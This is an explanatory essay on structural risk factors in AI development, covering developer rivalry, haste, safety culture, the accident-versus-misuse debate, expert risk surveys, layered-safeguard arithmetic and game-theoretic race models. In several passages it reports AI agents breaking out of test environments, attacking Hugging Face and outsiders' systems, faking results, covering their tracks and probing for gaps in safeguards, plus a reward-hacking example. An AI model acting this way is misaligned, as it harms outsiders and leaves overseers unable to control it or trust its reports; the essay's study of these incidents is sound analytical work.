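# Systemic and structural risk factors in AI development

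## Accidents, misuse and structure: the basic ideas

Structural risk factors in AI development are conditions surrounding the work that make harm more likely, regardless of what any one person intends. Writers on the subject often cite five: rivalry between developers, haste, deep uncertainty about what the systems will do, weak safety culture inside companies, and harms that fall on outsiders or are spread so thinly that nobody is held responsible. An older classification divides AI risks into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not want, and misuse, where a person uses a system for a harmful purpose. Researchers disagree about how much the structural conditions add to this classification, and some doubt that "structural risk" is a kind of risk at all.

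### A model held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for how it reported its work to users. Jain also described a trade-off: a model that keeps strictly to its permissions tends to give up when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models.

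Competition affects a decision like this whenever a developer stands to lose customers, investors or standing by being slower or more careful than its rivals. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that users responded to the news by promising to switch to models from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. There are few frontier developers, the companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of safety practices, covered nine leading companies that summer: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States and Britain, Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Their relative positions change quickly. Jackson counted Google among the trailing companies in September, but by November it held first place on a widely cited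 independent index, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Haste means working too fast to find and fix faults before the next step. OpenAI had planned an October launch, and its annual developer conference opened the day after the announcement. Rivalry often causes haste, but a company with no competitors can still set itself too tight a deadline.

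Mixed test results create ordinary uncertainty, which more testing may reduce. Deep uncertainty is worse because experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on which model of the world to use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources and found this kind of disagreement about the companies' strongest unreleased models. Some insiders thought researchers would find a way to control the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones entirely, a disagreement that a release committee cannot settle by rerunning the tests.

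Safety culture means the shared habits and beliefs that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger. It is weak where a warning harms the person who gives it and changes nothing. According to New York Times reporting republished in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees told executives earlier in 2026 that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously. The episode shows how a deadline can affect the response to a warning, but the warning concerned earlier models, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra.

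The last factor is that the harm from a decision can fall on people who did not make it, which economists call an externality. Over the summer, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Hugging Face knew who was responsible, but some harm spreads over so many people, causes or years that no single event or culprit stands out, as with a slow loss of privacy. There is even less pressure on anyone to prevent this diffuse harm. Withholding a model from release does not remove the risk to outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

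OpenAI still held the model back. Rivalry is a risk factor, and a risk factor does not determine the outcome. A risk is a possible harm with some probability, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's records. A risk factor is a condition that makes a harm more likely or more severe, as smoking does for lung cancer. In symbols, F is a risk factor for harm H if P(H | F) is greater than P(H | not F), other things being equal. Rivalry can therefore be dangerous even if it persists for years without a disaster, and one careful decision does not show that it is harmless. Adding rivalry to a list of harms and summing their risks could count some of the danger twice, because rivalry may already contribute to each harm on the list. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the same distinction at a larger scale. It treats AI itself as the risk factor and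 an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as the risk. Even limited AI systems might indirectly make such a catastrophe more likely.

### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set out the standard argument for looking at structure in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They accepted that accidents and misuse are real and that work on both is useful, but argued that both ideas direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Remedies then target that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, more robust software or punishment for the culprit, and people miss opportunities to intervene earlier.

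One historical example of structural risk is the European railway system of 1914. Because timetables interlocked, a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or hardly at all, and one prominent reading of the First World War holds that this helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, they contributed to an enormous harm even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

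Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural views by what one would change to reduce the risk. Someone taking the misuse view would change a malicious person's motives or access, while someone taking the accident view would change an engineer's competence or caution. In both cases, a change in one agent could greatly reduce the chance of harm. The structural view assumes that in many situations the risk would stay roughly the same after any such change. They give the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

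Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe influence in two directions. In the first, structure shapes AI. Their example is the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. An accident-centred analysis traces a harmful event back to the parts or actions that failed, so here it could stop at the vision system or at the disabled brake. A sociotechnical analysis treats people, organisations, incentives, rules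 and machines as one system and explains why that system allowed the harm, so it has to include the pressure from competitors and the new chief executive.

The crash supports the claim that incentives are part of the explanation. It gives less support to the stronger claim that changing one agent would have made no difference, since a single engineer who insisted on the brake might have saved a life. How replaceable each decision-maker is will vary and has to be determined empirically. Competitive pressure is probably worse between states, where no authority stands above the competitors. An official can see the danger clearly and still expect to be forced into it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed.

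In the second direction, AI shapes structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after a surprise attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is, and add milder examples that also require no malfunction or intent to harm: cyber operations in which attack outpaces defence, markets that tend towards monopoly, the replacement of workers, and the erosion of privacy.

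### A third kind of risk, or a way of looking?

Since 2019, several influential documents have put structural or systemic risks in their own category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and warns that the three overlap. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), uses four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment covers an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many agents, with no single agent at fault. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because each structural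 risk often needs its own approach, though it says some of its technical work should help with structural risks too.

Structural risk is hard to treat as a separate category because accidents and misuse have structural causes too. The Uber crash was an accident in the ordinary sense, and competition was one of its causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, concludes that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and whether changing them would reduce it more than another measure would.

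The post still distinguishes two groups of cases, which match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash and scenarios in which competent, well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to keep up economically or militarily. The second is harms that hardly look like AI risks, such as the nuclear case. Both groups overlap only partly with accidents and misuse. Whether structure is treated as a separate category or as a perspective matters in practice, because a company can leave a separate category for others to deal with. If rivalry also makes misuse and misalignment more likely, a plan for those two that ignores rivalry leaves out some of their causes.

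A sharper dispute broke out over the word "accident" on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger (2023) objected that the word absolves people who build and deploy a dangerous technology when they should have known better, and some almost certainly did. Krueger also rejected "misuse", because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little existential risk in exchange for a large personal gain. Krueger expected people to deploy AI recklessly, without properly accounting for externalities, and judged the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change. *Clarifications* cautions against assigning proportions of this kind, although it allows a structural category as long as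 its user admits that the edges are vague.

Other researchers defended the word "accident". John Wentworth said that it made him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody had actually mitigated, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Steven Byrnes wanted to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Byrnes said that newcomers keep assuming warnings about AI must refer to the second case.

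Krueger conceded Shah's point, but replied that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less care. Each side seems right about the danger in the other's vocabulary. A structural explanation need not excuse an engineer, who can act under heavy pressure and still be to blame. By the end they agreed on more than the heated exchange suggests. Krueger mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and Byrnes accepted this, offering an example that is neither in his sense of the words: two countries at war each deploy an AGI that does what its generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. They still disagreed about how sharply intended outcomes can be separated from unintended ones. Krueger thinks of intentions as incomplete instructions, so that many outcomes are neither clearly intended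 nor clearly unintended, while Byrnes regards those outcomes as edge cases.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* was followed by a comment in which its principal author went further, writing that the concept of structural risk mostly adds a confusing abstraction. Things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. Law offers a finer scale than accident and misuse. Krueger's post included a slide on legal notions of culpability, and a comment under *Clarifications* recommended a legal breakdown that runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance one should have known about), to accident, which nobody could have been expected to foresee. This scale works well for individual conduct. For example, an engineer who switches off a brake knowing that it might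 kill someone is reckless, whatever the pressure. But the scale cannot explain why many engineers at many companies would face the same temptation, so the idea of a structural risk factor still seems worth keeping despite the added abstraction.

### How experts rank competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare competition with other AI risks. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, but each expert rated the severity only of those within their own expertise. For 68 experts, these included "competitive dynamics", defined as racing by developers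 or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely.

For each risk an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts did this once for business as usual and once for a world of "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts against AI risks. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

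| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

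Specialists thus rated competition as highly as the gravest risks on the list. The whole panel was less concerned: when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, with 26.8%. Specialists may understand the danger better, or they may have chosen to study it because it already worried them.

There are three reasons to treat these percentages with caution. First, Saeri and colleagues caution that their panellists are not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Second, the threshold for catastrophe was low. Forecasting tournaments that set it far higher, at 800 million deaths in one case, produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. Third, the list includes competitive dynamics,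 a risk factor, alongside risks. If a company rushed out a model that then helped someone build a biological weapon, the deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the percentages can't be added to get a total risk.

The experts' estimate for competition fell from 16.6% to about 7% when they assumed mitigation, a larger proportional drop than for any other risk with exact figures. They may have thought competition was unusually easy to mitigate, but the larger drop could also reflect differences between the panellists, since different people rated each risk. The survey also didn't specify the mitigations, so one panellist might have pictured a binding international agreement and another a few voluntary promises.

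The experts largely agreed that developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies have the greatest responsibility to act. They judged users and the wider public most vulnerable to nearly every risk. Saeri and colleagues connect this gap between who is responsible and who is vulnerable to rivalry, in which a developer that slows down to work on safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself while most of the benefit goes to other people.

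## The view that safety depends on the model and its safeguards

Even when competition between developers is fierce, AI normally harms people through what a particular system does, as when an agent deletes a company's records or a car fails to brake. People who hold the accident-centred view conclude that most safety effort should go into the model and the safeguards around it. An engineer can study a harmful action, form a theory of its cause, change one thing and see whether the action happens again, which nobody can do with competition between developers.

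Supporters of this view also have an answer to the point about incentives. Suppose two companies are under the same pressure to release early, but one company's model reliably stays within its permissions and the other's only usually does. The first company's customers are safer, and they would still be safer if the pressure doubled. Better behaviour therefore helps whether or not anyone carries out a plan to reduce rivalry. This argument covers only harm from misbehaviour, so it doesn't apply to two armies whose AI systems both do what their generals want. It also assumes that a developer under pressure can still build the reliable model and can tell that it has, which is the main point of disagreement with the structural view.

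### Tracing harm back to a cause

The simplest tool is the chain of events, in which each event was necessary for the next, so removing any one would have prevented the harm. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes the classic version, Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s. Its five dominoes are a person's social environment and ancestry, a personal fault such as forgetfulness, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. All but the first mainly concern the individual. According to the review, the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and so its results. An investigator who uses Heinrich's model will tend to attribute an accident to a worker's carelessness.

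In root-cause analysis, an investigator works backwards from a harm, asking why it happened until they find a cause whose removal would have prevented it and would prevent others like it. In the Uber crash, this leads from the car to the disabled brake and then to competition, and the method has no rule for where to stop.

Investigators tend to stop at a cause that somebody can remove. This is easy to defend, because Uber could have switched emergency braking back on the same day and tested it on a closed track, but it could not have ended competition in self-driving cars. However, the next team of engineers will work under the same pressure and may disable a different safeguard.

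### From a cleaning robot to real investigations

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) brought this way of thinking into machine learning. It sorted accidents by where in the design process things had gone wrong, and illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster route |
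| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask about every object |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Unsafe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

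The scheme was appealing because it turned a vague worry into experiments. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. But then the robot would resist all change, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That also fails if "doing nothing" means letting go of a heavy box. Each proposal has a definite flaw that other researchers can reproduce and try to fix.

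*Concrete Problems* helped set the early technical agenda of AI safety, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), and its categories are still in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) bases its account of accidental catastrophe on them but adds that interactions with people, tools and institutions can create other ways to fail. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for aspects that existing frameworks handle badly. In the Uber crash, for example, engineers had deliberately switched off a brake, which fits none of the five problems because it is not a wrong objective, a shortage of supervision or a fault in learning.

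In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from the major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by breaking out of test environments, faking results or covering their tracks. On 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such cases. Developers would log incidents systematically and examine the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported.

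METR first asks which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. METR then asks about causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded this behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. The most demanding test is ablation, which means retraining without part of the data to see whether the behaviour goes away.

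Investigating a model's worrying behaviour is root-cause analysis under unusually good conditions. Investigators can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and vary one detail at a time, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. This work matters because first impressions are often wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on "model forensics", notes that when researchers have investigated worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. A developer that skips the investigation could train the model to drop a motive it never had.

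Such an investigation depends on the quality of its records. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to real systems belonging to outsiders. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and the missing transcripts included a fourth case, from January. In October METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour.

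Outsiders also need permission to investigate. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Even with that power, what an investigator learned would depend largely on the questions asked. The Decoder lists questions about models, safeguards and training. An investigator could answer all of them without asking about deadlines, although interviews with staff might still reveal that a deadline had cut the testing short.

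### Layered defences and the value of independence

To prevent harm, engineers usually rely on several safeguards at once, because no single one is good enough. The best-known image of this idea is the "Swiss cheese" model by the psychologist James Reason. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry in a US government glossary on patient safety, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is a convention for marking left and right on scans, another is the surgeon signing the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a third is a check of that mark in the operating room.

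The holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model represent organisational failures as well as technical ones. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* the analysis of risk explains that Reason distinguished active failures, the errors of front-line workers, from latent failures such as poor management decisions or flawed design. The model grew out of about a decade of work on how organisations produce accidents, as Larouzee (2020) recounts in *Good and bad reasons*. When the model is applied to AI, the slices are often only technical methods, which makes it easy to overlook a management decision that weakens several of them at once.

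Some arithmetic shows how much that omission can matter. Suppose a new model has a dangerous fault, and a company has three checks that might find it: an automated test suite, a team of people who attack the model, and a review of its training data. Each check misses 1 danger in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the fault is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000.

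Now suppose that in 1 release out of 1,000 a deadline leads managers to skip or gut all three checks. The chance of missing the fault becomes

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

The deadline leaves the checks as good as before in 999 releases out of 1,000, but it makes the overall risk a thousand times greater. Nearly all of that risk now comes from the deadline, so making each check ten times more accurate would hardly reduce it. Adding a fourth check that the deadline could not affect would cut the risk to about 1 in 10,000, even if that check missed 1 danger in 10.

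The whole argument depends on the checks being independent. In the first multiplication, the second 0.01 is the chance that the attackers miss a fault the test suite has already missed, and the third number is the chance that the data reviewers miss a fault that got past both. If the test suite misses mainly subtle faults, the attackers will probably do worse on those than on faults in general. If the attackers and data reviewers each missed half of the faults that reached them, the combined miss rate would be 1 in 400, even with no deadline. In an extreme case from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), ten methods that each fail 1 time in 10 all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but 1 time in 10 if their failures always coincide.

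Ordinary testing would not expose the problem. With the deadline included, each check on its own misses about 1.1 dangers in 100 instead of 1, a difference that few companies could measure. A company with ten releases a year would face a deadline that disables all the checks only once a century, on average.

### Putting the deadline in the fault tree

Defenders of the accident-centred view have a good reply, which is that engineers have known about common causes for decades and have a tool for them. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event at the top and works down to the combinations of smaller events that would produce it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For the company above, with A, B and C for the failures of the three checks in a normal release and D for the deadline, the tree is

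fault missed = D OR (A AND B AND C).

An analyst then lists the smallest sets of events that can cause the top event, which here are {D} and {A, B, C}. A set with only one member is a warning, because that event alone can defeat every safeguard. According to this reply, haste needs no special theory, because an analyst can include it in the tree in the same way as a shared power supply or a flood at a nuclear plant.

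This works when analysts have thought of the common cause, can define it as an event, and have records to estimate how often it happens. Nuclear engineers have many years of records on similar pumps and valves. A frontier developer makes few releases and changes its models and tests between them, so the 1 in 1,000 for the deadline would be close to a guess. The tree would still be worth drawing because it would show that one manager's decision affects all three checks.

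A standard fault tree works badly when a cause responds to the analysis, because it has no loops to represent the feedback. Managers who read that their checks miss 1 danger in 1,000,000 may feel free to bring the next release forward, and the tree's figure for deadline pressure is then out of date. Haste can also have gradual effects, such as tiring the testers, narrowing the tests and hurrying the analyst who estimates the probabilities, without producing anything that counts as a failed check.

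*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes the objection further, arguing that organisations often multiply small probabilities of component failure and then ignore the tiny result, which gives them a false sense of control. Accidents can also happen when every component meets its specification, so the paper favours system-theoretic methods, which look at interactions and control across the whole organisation. It criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. This criticism applies especially to AI agents, because an agent trying to get past its safeguards will look for gaps that line up across them.

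There is some evidence that AI safeguards share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making models safe against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit the usual way of training models: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. These three shared almost all their weaknesses. All of them could fail, for example, if judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it. Two more expensive methods avoided many of these weaknesses, but Dung and Mai doubt that private developers will pay for them, because of the risk of falling behind. If they are right, competition can lead companies to choose cheap methods that fail under the same conditions, even if it doesn't lead them to drop any safeguards. The comparison is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and safety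 testing, which may fail under different conditions, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the overall risk.

### The complaint about testing and blame

Dung and Mai's argument shows that an analysis of safeguards can include competition. Defenders of the accident-centred view still object that explanations starting from competition are very hard to test. Such an explanation fits a company that releases a dangerous model, but it also fits one that holds the model back, because a risk factor need not determine the outcome. An ablation test can publicly fail, but no one can run an equivalent test by removing competition from the AI industry. Researchers can compare companies, or the same company at different times, but there are few frontier developers and they differ in many ways besides the competitive pressure on them. The objection is a fair demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that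 structural causes are weak, since a powerful cause can be hard to isolate.

The second part of the complaint is Rohin Shah's worry that structural explanations serve as an excuse. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers, like any other manufacturer, should pay for the harm their faulty products cause (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

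Reason, by contrast, saw a danger in focusing on individual blame. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises his distinction between a person approach, which blames individuals for carelessness, and a system approach, which looks at the conditions they work in. Blame is more satisfying, but it ignores the conditions that led to the unsafe act and leaves them in place for the next worker. Assigning responsibility and fixing those conditions conflict less when the law holds the company responsible instead of the engineer. Hawley's rule would identify who must pay after an accident, and it would also give every developer a financial reason not to rush.

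## The view that competition pushes developers to take risks

Developers need a financial reason not to rush only if something pushes them to, and many economists and AI researchers think competition does. They argue that even developers who aren't greedy, and who understand the danger and weigh it sensibly, will take risks that none of them wants.

### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies are racing to build a very powerful AI system. The winner gets a prize worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Each company can be careful or fast.

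If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, so each can expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 20%. The fast company can then expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, and the careful one 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16. If both are fast, the odds are even again and the chance of catastrophe is 30%, which gives each of them 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35. The figures are invented, and this is what company A can expect:

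| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 47.5 | 16 |
| A is fast | 64 | 35 |

If A thinks B will be careful, A does better by going fast (64 against 47.5). If A thinks B will go fast, A again does better by going fast (35 against 16). B faces the same choice, so both go fast. Each gets 35 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of catastrophe is six times as high, even though neither company has misjudged anything.

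Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player has one choice that is best whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both chose differently. It is the simplest model of a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others do, or might, until all have less safety than they would choose together.

Now suppose that second place is worth 60, perhaps because the loser can still sell a good product. If both companies are careful, each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 76. If only one is fast, the fast company gets 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60) = 73.6 and the careful one gets 54.4. If both are fast, each gets 56.

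| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 76 | 54.4 |
| A is fast | 73.6 | 56 |

If both companies are careful, neither now gains by speeding up, because its payoff would fall from 76 to 73.6. If both are fast, neither gains by slowing down, because its payoff would fall from 56 to 54.4. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This is called an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will come.

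With these odds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if second place is worth less than about 52, and an assurance game if it is worth between about 52 and 66. Above that, each company does best by being careful, whatever its rival does.

Which game the companies are in determines what kind of agreement could work. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful is not enough, because each company gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its word. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining the company that rushes. In the assurance game, each company wants to keep the promise as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so inspection may be enough. It may not need much trust. If second place is worth 60, a company should be careful when it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to be careful.

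### Capability, safety and enmity

The value of losing is also central to the best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model replaces the choice between careful and fast with a continuous scale. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. The team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

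From then on, only the winner's precautions count. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the game above, enmity was 1 when second place was worth nothing and 0.4 when second place was worth 60.

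The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, the teams usually differ so much in skill that this rarely changes the winner, but if μ is 0.5, it often does.

Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own choice, both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. The value of s can be found by considering what happens if one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε.

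- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/μ.
- In the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/2.

The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e).

Safety can't exceed 1, so if μ is at least 2e, both teams take every precaution. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(2e). If μ and e are both 1, that chance is 50%, and halving the enmity, e, to 0.5 reduces it to zero.

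With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(en), so five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 face an 80% chance of disaster. A team still gains as much as before from a small cut in safety, but it wins only one race in five, so the added danger from its own AI harms it less often.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity. Teams could also share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models this as a promise by every team to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams consider money spent on those causes a fifth as bad as a disaster. The teams then behave as if enmity had fallen from 1 to 0.56, and in the two-team example the chance of disaster drops from 50% to 10%. However, the winner would have to keep its promise, and Bova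 and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt any legal action to enforce it.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result came from comparing teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

When both teams have full information, the stronger team chooses its safety level, s, based on its lead, Δ. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the weaker team. Letting the stronger team win is worth (1 − e)s to the weaker team. These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the stronger team can choose without giving the weaker team a reason to overtake it. If the teams are equally capable, that level is zero.

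Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If each team knows only its own capabilities, weak teams take risks to compensate, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If teams know everyone's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. When skill differs widely, close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, so the risk is higher when teams know everyone's capabilities than when they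 know only their own. But when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, knowing rivals' capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be a weak one.

In this model the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in a model of a race between two states. The odds of winning depend on the difference in their scores multiplied by a number, m, called decisiveness. When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win.

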